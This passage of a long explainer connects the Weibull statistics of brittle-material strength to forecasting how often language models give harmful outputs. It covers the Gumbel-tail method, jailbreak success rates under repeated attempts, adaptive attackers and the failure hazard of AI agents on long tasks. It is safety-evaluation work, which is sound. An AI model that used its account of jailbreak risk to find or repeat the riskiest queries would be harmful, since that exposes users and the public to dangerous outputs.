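The size effect depends on how the load spreads when fibres break. Alava and colleagues explain that if all surviving fibres share the load equally, the strength per fibre approaches a fixed value above zero as the bundle grows, and its scatter shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of fibres. If only the nearest neighbours take the extra load, one break can set off others, and average strength falls in proportion to 1/ln N.

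In *Fishnet Statistics for Strength Scaling of Nacreous Imbricated Lamellar Materials*, Luo and Bažant (2017) studied an intermediate case. They modelled nacre, the layered material inside some shells, as a net under tension and ran up to a million simulations. When one link broke, the stress in the worst-affected neighbours rose by 60%, but four links away it changed by less than 5%. The net often survived its first break. Under the weakest-link formula, any broken link means the net has failed, so for known link strengths the formula gives an upper bound on the net's probability of failure.

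Cracks can also shield one another from stress. Katz cites an example from the statistician Epstein in which one notch in a bent beam concentrates the stress, but many equally deep notches close together reduce the stress at each tip.

Alava and colleagues tested the theory on simulated networks of electrical fuses, in which current represents stress and each fuse burns out at a random level. Many fuses failed before the network did, and the networks' strengths followed neither a Weibull nor a modified Gumbel distribution. The researchers concluded in 2009 that the assumptions behind the Weibull distribution are generally difficult to demonstrate for real materials. They accepted the basic argument that larger samples are more likely to contain weak regions, but thought a quantitative theory was still elusive.

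Later experiments have not overturned that judgement. In *Average yielding and weakest link statistics in micron-scale plasticity* (2013), Ispánovity, Hegyi and colleagues compressed microscopic copper pillars and simulated the motion of the defects inside them. The stress needed to reach a given deformation followed a Weibull distribution even though these defects interact over long distances, so interaction doesn't rule out such a distribution. But the researchers studied only one size with each method, so their results cannot show whether strength scales with size as the law predicts.

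### Concrete and other quasi-brittle materials

In concrete, a zone of small cracks forms ahead of the main crack and absorbs energy as it grows. Engineers call materials that crack this way quasi-brittle. The zone has a roughly fixed width, so it takes up much of a small beam but very little of a dam.

Zdeněk Bažant, a civil engineer at Northwestern University, developed a theory in which this zone produces a size effect even without random flaws. Alava and colleagues derive it from Griffith's energy balance. For structures of the same shape, with main cracks in proportion to their size L, the result is approximately

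σ = σ₀/√(1 + L/L₀)

where σ₀ is the strength of a very small structure and L₀ is proportional to the width of the damaged zone. Well below L₀, size hardly matters. Well above it, strength falls as 1/√L, as Griffith's theory predicts for a large crack.

Tests on small specimens can lead engineers to underestimate the size effect at larger sizes. In Bažant's formula, strength falls by 26% between L₀/10 and L₀, and by 57% between L₀ and 10L₀. An engineer who fitted Weibull's power law to the smaller range would expect only another 26% fall over the larger one.

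This calculation applies when a structure already has a large crack. For structures without one, Luo and Bažant describe a modified weakest-link model with a limited number of links. Each link is a block of material large enough to represent the material's internal structure. Only the lower part of the resulting strength distribution follows Weibull's law, and that part shrinks as the number of links falls. Alava and colleagues considered it unresolved how accumulated damage affects the strength of such structures.

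### What engineers check before they extrapolate

Engineers examine fracture surfaces under a microscope to find the flaw that started each break, so that they avoid fitting one modulus to two kinds of flaw or using volume in the formula when they should use area. Strength measurements alone may not show whether the flaws are on the surface or inside the material. Quinn (2003), in *Weibull Strength Scaling for Standardized Rectangular Flexure Specimens*, showed that if bars have the same cross-section, the predicted ratio of strengths between two bending tests is the same for both types. Confirming the type of flaw can be difficult, and Quinn and Quinn (2009), in *A Practical and Systematic Review of Weibull Statistics for Reporting Strengths*, name this as a particular problem with dental materials.

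The location of a break can also show that the assumed stress is wrong. He and Wong analysed tests on Douglas-fir crossarms, the horizontal timbers that carry power lines. Simple beam theory predicts the highest tension near the central support, but a notable number of the timbers failed around a pin hole. They estimated the stress along the timber from the breaking loads and locations together, and found higher stress near the pins than beam theory predicts. An engineer who had only the breaking loads might have blamed those failures on weak wood.

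Strengths from different tests are not directly comparable, because they depend on the specimen's size and shape and on how it was loaded. ASTM's standard C1683 gives formulas for converting between them. The formulas in ASTM (2015) assume a Weibull distribution with no threshold, flaws that do not change with time, and no slow crack growth. They do not test these assumptions, so engineers need separate evidence that a material meets them.

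All these checks can still miss very weak parts. A sample of 30 specimens covers failure probabilities down to about 1 in 60, while Danzer and colleagues put the tolerated failure probability of a component at around 1 in a million. A proof test avoids having to extrapolate from one to the other by loading every part above its intended working stress and discarding those that break.

The large ceramic part from the earlier example has a mean strength of 200 MPa and a modulus of 10. At a working stress of 100 MPa, about 6 parts in 10,000 would fail. A proof test at 150 MPa would break about 3.4% of the parts, including all those too weak for service. The survivors should be safe at 100 MPa, even if the estimated modulus was wrong.

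This holds only if the test stresses the same regions as real use and the flaws do not grow during the test or afterwards. Flaws in glass can grow because water attacks glass under stress. Katz notes that the strength of glass in ordinary air depends on humidity, temperature and how long the load lasts, so a glass part that passes a proof test can still break later at a lower stress.

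## How is a model's worst query at deployment forecast from a small evaluation?

An engineer can estimate the strength of a large part by breaking a few dozen small bars and extrapolating. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a similar calculation for language models. A developer measures the elicitation probabilities of perhaps 1,000 queries, fits a line to the highest ones, and extends it to estimate the highest probability among 100,000 queries. This can work even if the evaluation produces no harmful outputs. For example, a developer whose 100 test jailbreaks all failed could estimate whether any of 10,000 more from the same source would succeed.

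Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. The method can fail in the same way as the lake prediction. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and readings taken above that layer don't show the drop.

### The procedure

Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method because it assumes that the riskiest queries follow the Gumbel family of extreme-value distributions. All logarithms are natural.

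1. Draw M queries at random from the source that will also supply the deployment queries. This could be past usage, a small beta test or a program that generates jailbreaks.
2. Obtain the elicitation probability p of each query, either by sampling many outputs or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful text.
3. Convert each p to an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p). The inner step gives the negative log-probability, L = −log p, and the outer step gives ψ = −log L.
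4. Rank the scores from highest to lowest, and estimate the survival function S at the i-th highest as i/(M + 1).
5. Fit the line log S = aψ + b to the ten highest scores by least squares.
6. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score that only one query in n exceeds: ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
7. Convert that score back to a probability, p = e^(−L), where L = e^(−ψ).

With 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores receive survival estimates from 10/1,001 down to 1/1,001, so the line is fitted to queries between about the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels. The other 990 scores affect the forecast only by being lower than these ten. This keeps ordinary queries from distorting the fit but leaves just ten data points, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the evaluation set.

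The formula in step 4 is one of several in common use, and the choice shifts the forecast somewhat. Jones and colleagues do not state the formula in their text, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred it from the points on a published graph of the fit.

They also point out that the forecast depends on which variable's errors the regression minimises. Step 5 minimises the errors in log S and then solves the line for ψ. A forecaster could instead minimise the errors in ψ directly. The two lines agree only if the ten points lie exactly on a straight line. Otherwise, the line from step 5 gives the higher forecast at any level beyond the evaluation data.

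### A worked example

Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the one-in-100 query has p = 0.0001 and the one-in-1,000 query has p = 0.001. For simplicity, assume that the ten scores used in the fit lie exactly on the fitted line, although real scores would scatter around it.

Between the two levels, L falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and ψ rises by 0.288, while log S falls by log 10, or 2.303. The slope is therefore a = −2.303/0.288 ≈ −8.0, and substituting either point into the equation gives b ≈ −22.4. Steps 6 and 7 give the remaining rows of the table.

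| One query in n | Score ψ | L | Elicitation probability p | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 9.21 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 5.18 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 3.89 | 2% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 2.91 | 5% | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies L by 0.75, so L is proportional to n^(−1/8). Jones and colleagues report this power law between the number of queries, n, and the negative log-probability of the riskiest queries, L.

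The second logarithm prevents impossible forecasts. If the developer extended a straight line through log p instead of ψ, p would rise tenfold with each row, reaching 100% at a million queries and 1,000% at ten million. On the ψ scale, L shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so p approaches 100% but can't exceed it.

The sixth step differs from the paper by Jones and colleagues, which prints the solution as −(log n − b)/a, with the wrong sign on b. In this example, the printed formula would put the one-in-1,000 query at 97%, although the line passes through 0.1% there. It must be a misprint, since forecasts made with it would bear no relation to the data. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct solution.

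The example in the opening section had the same one-in-100 value, but its one-in-1,000 value was 0.002 instead of 0.001. For a million queries, the same calculation gives about 15% in that example, so doubling one measured probability nearly triples the forecast. Fitting to ten scores reduces the influence of each one, but the highest score still has a large effect on the slope.

### Three measures of risk

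A developer may worry about one very dangerous query, the number of dangerous queries, or whether anything bad will happen at all. Jones and colleagues define a measure for each and calculate all three from the same fitted line.

**Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries. It matters most when users can repeat or share the worst query. The forecast is the tail quantile Q(n), which is 2% for 100,000 queries in the worked example.

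The worst query depends on which queries users send, so even a perfectly fitted line can't predict it exactly. The earlier formula for the largest of n draws gives the size of this uncertainty. If the line in the example were exactly right, the worst of 100,000 queries would have an elicitation probability between 1.2% and 6.9% in nine deployments out of ten.

A forecast can include this uncertainty by giving the probability that the worst query exceeds a chosen level, as Angell and colleagues do. In the example, the chance that at least one of a million queries has p above 10% is about 14%. Angell and colleagues needed to extrapolate less, because their deployment set was only a little over twice the size of their evaluation set.

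**Behaviour frequency** is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. It counts queries that produce the behaviour fairly reliably, not those that do so once in a thousand attempts. To forecast it, the developer converts the threshold to a score and uses the line to find S at that score. For a threshold of 10%, the score is −0.83 and the line gives log S ≈ −15.7, so the behaviour frequency is about one query in 6.6 million.

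For a threshold of 50%, the estimate is about one query in 100 billion. This requires extending the line eight orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, while Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude.

**Aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one bad output when the model answers each deployment query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

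This forecast depends on every query, so the fitted tail alone is not enough. Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing n elicitation probabilities at random. For each simulated query, they draw a random number between 0 and 1 and treat it as the query's rank in the distribution. If the rank is below 1 − 1/M, they take the corresponding value from the evaluation set, and otherwise they take it from the fitted line. With M = 1,000, about one simulated query in 1,000 gets its probability from the line.

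Those few queries can account for much of the risk. In the worked example, the riskiest 1% of queries produce about 5.4 bad outputs per million queries, and 3.0 of these come from queries beyond the one-in-1,000 level, where the developer has no measurements. The next table counts only this riskiest 1%, so the total risk would be somewhat higher.

| Deployment queries | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
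|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 42% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 99.6% |

Across a million queries, at least one bad output is almost certain, even though the worst query would probably fail to produce one on any given attempt. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high even when no individual query had a high elicitation probability. A developer who looked only for reliable jailbreaks would miss this risk.

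### Why expect a straight line?

Jones and colleagues expect log S to be linear in ψ, both because of the extreme value theorem and by analogy with how language models improve during training.

If the highest of many scores follows a Gumbel distribution, the probability that it is at most x has the form exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. For large n, the same probability is approximately e^(−nS(x)). Setting the two exponents equal gives

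log S(x) = −x/β + μ/β − log n

With n fixed, this is a straight line in x with slope −1/β. In the worked example, β is 1/8. The scores don't have to follow a Gumbel distribution, as long as their maximum does.

The theorem permits two other families as well, though, and nothing in it favours the Gumbel family for elicitation scores. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, describe the corresponding result for values above a high threshold u. Whenever the theorem applies, the fraction of those values that exceed u by more than y is approximately

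(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is zero, the expression becomes e^(−y/σ), and its logarithm is a straight line. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavier and the line bends upwards. If ξ is negative, the tail is lighter and ends at a maximum score. The Gumbel-tail method sets ξ to zero without estimating it.

The next table shows how much the assumed shape of the tail can matter. Every row fits the same two measured points as the worked example and differs only in that shape.

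| Assumed tail of the scores | Forecast p at 10,000 queries | At 100,000 | At 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = −0.2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| ξ = 0 (Gumbel-tail method) | 0.6% | 2% | 5% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 1.3% | 12% | 51% |
| Normal distribution | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

Ten scores are too few to estimate the shape parameter ξ precisely, since the standard error is roughly 0.3. Jones and colleagues suggest testing how well each extreme-value family fits before every forecast, but they leave this to later work.

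The last row illustrates a further difficulty, because the normal and lognormal distributions both belong to the Gumbel family but neither gives a straight line. A straight line overshoots the normal distribution's tail, as an earlier example showed. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the lognormal doesn't give a straight line either. Its tail is heavier than an exponential one, so the forecast is too low. For distributions in this family, the theorem implies that extrapolating to a fixed multiple of the evaluation size, such as 100 times, becomes more accurate as the evaluation grows, but 1,000 queries may still be too few.

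The choice of scale also needs justification, because a material's strength and the logarithm of its strength can belong to different families, and so can p and ψ. The theorem gives no reason to expect a straight line for ψ in particular. The second argument is an attempt to justify that expectation.

That argument starts from the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues reported for language models in 2020. A model's average loss on text it hasn't seen falls as a power of the amount of compute or data used in training. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, so it and L are the same kind of quantity. Jones and colleagues reason that searching through more queries for the one most likely to produce a harmful text is also a form of optimisation. If each extra query works like an extra step of training, L for the best query so far should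 fall as a power of n, which would make ψ rise in proportion to log n, the straight line the method needs.

The argument gives a reason to try ψ before other scales, but it is weak evidence that the line is straight. Each step of training builds on the previous ones, whereas each new query in this method is drawn independently. Training laws also describe an average over a large amount of text, while the worst query is a single extreme case. With independent draws, how quickly the maximum grows depends only on the distribution of scores, and the analogy to training gives no information about that distribution. Jones and colleagues present the analogy only as intuition for one possible relationship.

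The better support is empirical. Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities by sampling repeatedly from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they plotted the highest values, many, but not all, of the curves were roughly straight at the upper end. A developer can make the same plot before relying on a forecast. The plot can show a bend within the evaluation data, but not one that begins beyond it.

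### The log-normal baseline

Jones and colleagues tested whether focusing on the tail helps by comparing their method with a simpler one that uses every score. They assumed that the scores are normally distributed, with the mean and standard deviation of all M scores. This is equivalent to assuming that L is log-normal, which gives the baseline its name. They forecast the worst-query risk as the expected maximum of n draws from the fitted distribution, and the aggregate risk by simulating draws from it. Chaplin made the same kind of assumption about the distribution of metal bars' strengths.

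The baseline can go wrong in two ways. The last row of the previous table shows the first. A normal tail falls faster than an exponential one, so even a normal curve that matches both measured points gives a forecast of 2.5% at a million queries, half that of the Gumbel-tail method. If the scores really are normal, this forecast is correct and the Gumbel-tail method's straight line is too pessimistic.

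The second problem is that the fitted curve may not match those points at all. Every query has equal weight in the mean and standard deviation, so both depend mostly on the ordinary queries. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 queries in the worked example have scores centred on −3.0, or about two bad outputs per billion, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding the ten riskiest queries, whose scores were used earlier to fit the line, raises the standard deviation only to 0.26.

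The resulting normal curve gives p = 0.00015 for the one-in-1,000 query, although the developer measured 0.001. For the worst query in a million, the baseline forecast is about 0.4%, compared with 5% from the Gumbel-tail method. The baseline is lower because its curve is fitted to the whole distribution, so the evidence of a heavier tail has little effect on it.

The gap is far larger for behaviour frequency. On the Gumbel-tail line, one query in 6.6 million has an elicitation probability above 10%. On the fitted normal curve, such queries are about a billion times rarer. Both curves are so steep at this level that a modest difference in scores produces a very large difference in frequency. Jones and colleagues found that the log-normal baseline's moderate underestimates of the highest scores led to extreme underestimates of behaviour frequency.

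The baseline's mean and standard deviation, computed from 1,000 scores, vary much less between evaluation sets than the Gumbel-tail method's line, which is fitted to ten. The baseline should therefore give steadier forecasts when the normal distribution describes the tail well. The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts have more random error but depend less on the behaviour of ordinary queries.

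## Is the language-model forecast the same mathematics as Weibull's size effect?

The language-model forecast uses the same mathematics as Weibull's size effect when new queries are drawn from one source. The straight line in the Gumbel-tail method is the lower tail of Weibull's strength distribution on a logarithmic scale, with the negative log-probability L in place of strength. A few lines of algebra show this, so results about brittle parts also apply to these queries. They do not apply to repeated attempts at one query or to the steps of a long task, although people use the word "scale" for those too.

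### From the fitted line to Weibull's law

The method fits the line log S = aψ + b to the riskiest queries, where S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Because ψ = −log L, a query scores above ψ exactly when its L is below e^(−ψ). Call that value t, so that ψ = −log t. The slope a is negative, so the line becomes log S = |a| log t + b, and taking the exponential of both sides gives

fraction of queries with L at most t = e^b × t^|a|

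Weibull assumed the same power law, (σ/σ₀)^m, for the fraction of links that break at or below a stress σ. In the language-model forecast, L corresponds to a link's strength and |a| to the modulus m. In the running example, a is about −8 and b about −22.4, so the fraction of queries with L at or below t is (t/16.4)⁸. Halving t makes this fraction 256 times smaller.

For n queries, the probability that all of them have an L above t is very close to exp(−n e^b t^|a|), which is the Weibull distribution with the number of queries in place of volume. The smallest L therefore falls as n^(−1/|a|). A ceramic with a modulus of 8 keeps 42% of its strength at 1,000 times the volume. In the example, L falls by the same factor, from 6.91 for the one-in-1,000 query to 2.91 for the one-in-a-million query.

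The method is named after Gumbel because it works with ψ instead of L. The highest of n scores is at most x with probability exp(−n e^b e^(−|a|x)), so it follows a Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of a Weibull variable always has a distribution of this type.

| Brittle part | Language model |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Query |
| Stress at which the flaw breaks the part | L of the query |
| Volume, V | Number of queries, n |
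| Weibull modulus, m | −a, the slope of the fitted line with its sign reversed |
| Strength of the part | Smallest L, which belongs to the worst query |
| Strength falls as V^(−1/m) | Smallest L falls as n^(1/a) |
| Threshold stress | Ceiling on the elicitation probability p |
| Small test bars | Evaluation set |
| Large part in service | Deployment set |

Test bars correspond only loosely to the evaluation set. A test bar contains many flaws, and the engineer learns the strength of only the weakest. A forecaster measures every query separately, and most of the scores lie outside the tail. An engineer can therefore use all 30 strengths to estimate the modulus, while the Gumbel-tail method uses ten scores out of 1,000. A forecaster could imitate test bars by splitting the 1,000 queries into ten groups of 100 and keeping the smallest L from each.

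With a modulus of 8, the strengths of nominally identical ceramic parts have a standard deviation of 15% of their mean, whatever the size of the part. The same calculation applies to L, so if a developer could repeat the same deployment many times, the L of the worst query would also have a standard deviation of about 15% of its mean. At 100,000 queries, a change of one standard deviation in L multiplies or divides p by about 1.7.

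### How many failures should a developer expect?

The power law also gives the average of p over all queries, and so the expected number of bad outputs. Since p = e^(−L), we weight e^(−t) by the density of queries at each value t of L, which is the derivative of the fraction above:

mean of p = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) × e^b |a| t^(|a|−1) dt = e^b × Γ(|a| + 1)

Γ is the gamma function, and for a whole number m, Γ(m + 1) is the factorial m!. In the example, the mean is about 8!/16.4⁸, or just under 8 in a million. If a million users each send one query, the developer should expect about eight bad outputs, even though the worst of those queries fails only about 5% of the time.

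These failures come from many moderately risky queries. About half come from queries with p below 1 in 2,000, and only about two fifths from queries rarer than one in 1,000. A ceramic part, by contrast, breaks only at its weakest flaw. The weakest-link model describes the risk from the worst query, but aggregate risk depends on a sum over all queries, and the worst one may contribute little to it.

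The closed form holds only if the fitted line also describes the less extreme queries. The line can't describe all of them, because it reaches 100% of queries at L = 16.4, but cutting it off there changes the mean by less than 1%. The mean could change more if the true curve bends away from the line among ordinary queries. The riskiest 1% of queries account for 5.4 failures per million, and the formula adds about 2.3 for the remaining 99%. The true contribution of that 99% could be anywhere from almost nothing to 99 per million, with the upper limit reached if every one of those queries had p just below the one-in-100 value of 0.0001.

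Jones and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulation of aggregate risk by using the line only beyond the data. The closed form is better suited to a quick check. If its result is far from the average of the measured values, the line does not extend to ordinary queries.

### Must some query come close to certain failure?

The power law e^b × t^|a| reaches zero only at t = 0, so it implies that some fraction of queries has L below any positive value we choose. Since L = 0 means p = 1, it also implies that a large enough deployment will eventually include a query that fails almost every time. The evaluation data don't establish this. Weibull's law for ceramics contains the same assumption when the engineer sets the threshold stress to zero.

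A ceiling on p would act as a threshold. Suppose a developer adds an output filter that independently blocks 99 of every 100 bad outputs. Then p can't exceed 1% for any query, and L can't fall below log 100, or 4.61. The correct power law then uses t − 4.61 instead of t.

We can fit this version to the same two measurements. At the one-in-100 level, L is 9.21, which is 4.61 above the threshold. At the one-in-1,000 level, it is 6.91, which is 2.30 above the threshold. The distance halves with each tenfold increase in n, so the modulus is log 10/log 2, or about 3.3, instead of 8. Allowing for a threshold reduced the modulus of the silicon nitride specimens in much the same way. The forecasts for the worst query are now much lower.

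| Deployment queries | Worst-query risk, no ceiling | With a 1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.7% |

The two versions agree exactly at both measured levels, so those measurements can't show which is right. A ceiling means that the score ψ has a maximum, which Schwarzer and Niekum list among the cases where log S is not linear. The Gumbel-tail forecast is then too high, so assuming no ceiling is the cautious choice, as assuming a zero threshold is for ceramics.

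The expected number of failures is much less sensitive to this choice. With the ceiling, the riskiest 1% of queries produce about 4.5 bad outputs per million instead of 5.4, while the forecast for the worst query in a million falls by a factor of seven. A developer who doubts the assumption can therefore trust the forecast of total failures more than the forecast for the worst query.

There is weak evidence that success rates have a ceiling. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed how often a single attempt solved a maths problem or jailbroke a model. In most of their data, the highest success rate was only about 0.01 or 0.1, and they needed an adjustable maximum to fit the distributions well. But they had only 128 problems and 159 prompts, and the highest rate in such a small sample may be far below the highest possible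 rate. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, later found that the adjustable maximum did not improve predictions on similar data. Those predictions depended mainly on the lowest success rates, though, so this doesn't settle whether there is a ceiling.

### Where the likeness ends

A part breaks once, at a definite load that measures its strength, whereas a query fails by chance at each attempt. Making k attempts at every query mostly exposes those with p above about 1/k, or L below log k, so the number of attempts is loosely comparable to the load. But the boundary is blurred, since some queries with L above log k fail and some with L below it don't. A developer also can't discard the queries that fail, as an engineer can discard parts that break in a proof test, because users supply the queries.

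Crack mechanics explains a ceramic's modulus, but no measured property of a neural network yet explains |a|, the corresponding exponent in the language-model forecast. This exponent depends on the source of queries as well as the model, so a different jailbreak generator may give a different value for the same model.

Schwarzer and Niekum have shown that developers can change the tail without such an explanation. They fine-tuned a small language model to make its own forecast more accurate, using a game in which the model must keep a password secret. The squared forecast error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60. Like a manufacturer improving a ceramic by trial and error, they changed the tail without identifying which features of the network control it.

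Finally, users can choose their queries, which has no counterpart in the size effect. The size effect assumes that a larger part contains more material of the same kind, and the forecast likewise assumes that a larger set of queries contains more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues tested attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers. An attacker who does adapt can move towards riskier queries much faster than n random draws would. Someone who finds the one-in-a-million query in the example and only repeats it has a better than even chance of a bad output within 13 attempts.

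### Repeated attempts at one query

If each attempt at a query has a fixed probability p of producing the behaviour, then the probability that k independent attempts all avoid it is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. This calculation doesn't involve extreme-value theory, because p is the same for every attempt.

The average over many queries behaves differently. In 2024, two groups gave models thousands of attempts at each maths problem or jailbreak prompt. The negative logarithm of the average success rate often fell as a power of the number of attempts, k, much more slowly than an exponential. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the problems and prompts individually followed the exponential rule, and that the power law came from the spread in their per-attempt success rates, p.

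The simplest case is a set of queries with p spread evenly between 0 and 1. After k attempts, the average probability that a query has not yet produced the behaviour is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

After 999 attempts, this is 0.1%. A query with p = 0.5 has about a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of avoiding the behaviour that long, so nearly all the queries that still avoid it have a very small p. As k grows, the average depends on an ever smaller group of queries with the smallest p.

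Schaeffer and colleagues proved a more general result. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), then the fraction of queries that have not produced a failure after k attempts falls as k^(−α). Under mild conditions, a power law in k also implies a power-law density near zero. The proof uses the same kind of integral as the formula for the mean of p.

It also explains an exception, Llama 3 8B, where attacks succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Every prompt succeeded against this model within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the average down.

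The exponent α depends on the queries for which the behaviour is nearly impossible, and |a| depends on those at the opposite end of the distribution, for which it is most likely. A developer can't calculate one from the other. The developer needs α to predict how many harmful requests a model will still refuse after an attacker has tried each one 10,000 times, and |a| for the worst-query forecast.

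Later work supports the explanation but makes prediction look harder. Kazdan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, tested forecasts against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. Extending a straight line on logarithmic axes often predicted success rates above 100%. The earlier paper's method of fitting a distribution did better but consistently underestimated the success rate after many attempts. Kazdan and colleagues got the best results by assuming that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, and fitting it directly to the counts of successes and attempts. They also assumed that attempts are independent, which excludes attackers who learn from earlier failures.

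*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that such forecasts depend on the assumed distribution. If an evaluation makes n attempts at every problem and records how many problems had each number of successes, those counts determine only the first n moments of the distribution of p (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ). Distributions with different values of α can produce exactly the same counts, no matter how many problems the evaluation includes.

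Singh and Singh measured the resulting uncertainty on public data. With 16 attempts per problem, the fraction still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could vary by a factor of 1.5 for one set of coding problems and by more than 2,600 for one set of maths problems. With 64 attempts, the range for the maths problems shrank to about 4%. The beta distribution's forecasts were moderately too high in three of their four cases, but the fourth underestimated the unsolved fraction by a factor of more than 85.

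### Steps in a long task

Adding steps also makes a task larger. If all n steps must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability q, the task succeeds with probability qⁿ. This is Chaplin's formula for a long bar under a fixed load. The Weibull modulus does not appear in the formula because the load never changes.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that AI agents follow this rule. An agent is a model that carries out a task, such as writing and testing a program, through many actions. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that measures a task's length by how long a human takes to do it. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of fatal error in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, which he called the agent's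 half-life.

If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be log 0.8/log 0.5, or 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% length was 59 minutes, so the 80% length should have been about 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes. Across models, however, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the 80% lengths were four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths. With a constant hazard, they would be about three times shorter.

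In February 2026, Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. New fits to METR's data used a Weibull distribution in task length t, so that the probability of success falls as exp(−(t/s)^k), where s is a reference length. A shape k of 1 means a constant hazard, and a smaller k means that the hazard falls as the task proceeds. The fits gave a k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. This k is unrelated to the modulus |a|, which is also an exponent in a Weibull distribution but describes how strongly queries differ from each other.

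Even that conclusion may result from averaging. Ord had warned in a footnote to the first paper that if each task had its own constant hazard, the average hazard across tasks would appear to fall, because agents fail the hard tasks early and the easy ones remain. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect in repeated attempts. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a single curve of success against task length can't show whether the hazard falls within each task or only differs between tasks. Curves like METR's are compatible even with a hazard that rises during each task.

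Zhao solved this by using repeated runs of the same task. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a 60-minute task with the same hazard. The curve for two successes should therefore match the curve for one success, shifted by one doubling of task length. A falling hazard would make the shift larger than one doubling, and a rising hazard would make it smaller.

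In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose shift was clearly larger than one doubling, so the repeated runs do not support a falling hazard. For the five models with the longest task lengths in METR's first data release, the shift was clearly less than one doubling, which suggests a rising hazard. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the hazard accelerates and that success sometimes collapses within 16 self-directed steps.

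Zhao's result is less well supported in METR's newer release. When he used only tasks that humans had been timed completing, none of the ten leading models showed a clear effect. The analysis also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. If difficulty grows faster than human working time, the hazard would appear to rise even if agents did not get worse as they worked. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run the same task at several lengths.

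A developer can't treat a 500-step run as 500 independent queries, because the steps depend on each other in ways that nobody has yet worked out. The Gumbel-tail method can still apply if the developer treats the starting task as the query and defines p as the probability that a complete run shows the behaviour. The number of queries is then the number of tasks, and p already accounts for any change in hazard during a run.

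## How are very small probabilities of bad outputs measured?

The Gumbel-tail method starts from the elicitation probability p of each query in the evaluation set. In the running example, the ten queries that determine the forecast have p between 0.0001 and 0.001, so even the riskiest query produces a bad output only about once in 1,000 samples. Measuring probabilities this small takes more compute than any other step of the method, and researchers have tried several ways to reduce it.

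### The cost of repeated sampling

The direct way to estimate p is to sample many outputs and count the bad ones. If p = 0.0001, 10,000 outputs contain one bad output on average, but more than a third of such samples contain none. To have a 95% chance of estimating p within a factor of two, a developer needs enough outputs to expect about eight bad ones, or 80,000 outputs for a single query. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries would need 80 million, because the developer doesn't know in advance which queries are the riskiest.

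The number of outputs needed rises in inverse proportion to the probability p. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that estimating a probability of one in a billion with a 10% standard error would take about 100 billion outputs.

### The probability of one fixed text

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues computed probabilities directly instead of sampling. For each dangerous substance, they chose one harmful text and calculated the probability that the model would reply with exactly that text. A single forward pass, or one run of the network over the query and the text together, gives the probability of each token in the text given everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. If a text has 12 tokens and each has a probability of 0.3, the whole text has a probability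 of 0.3¹², or about one in two million.

They also used the probability of one informative keyword, given the query and the part of the text before the keyword. This takes just as little compute and gives larger probabilities, but it corresponds to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer.

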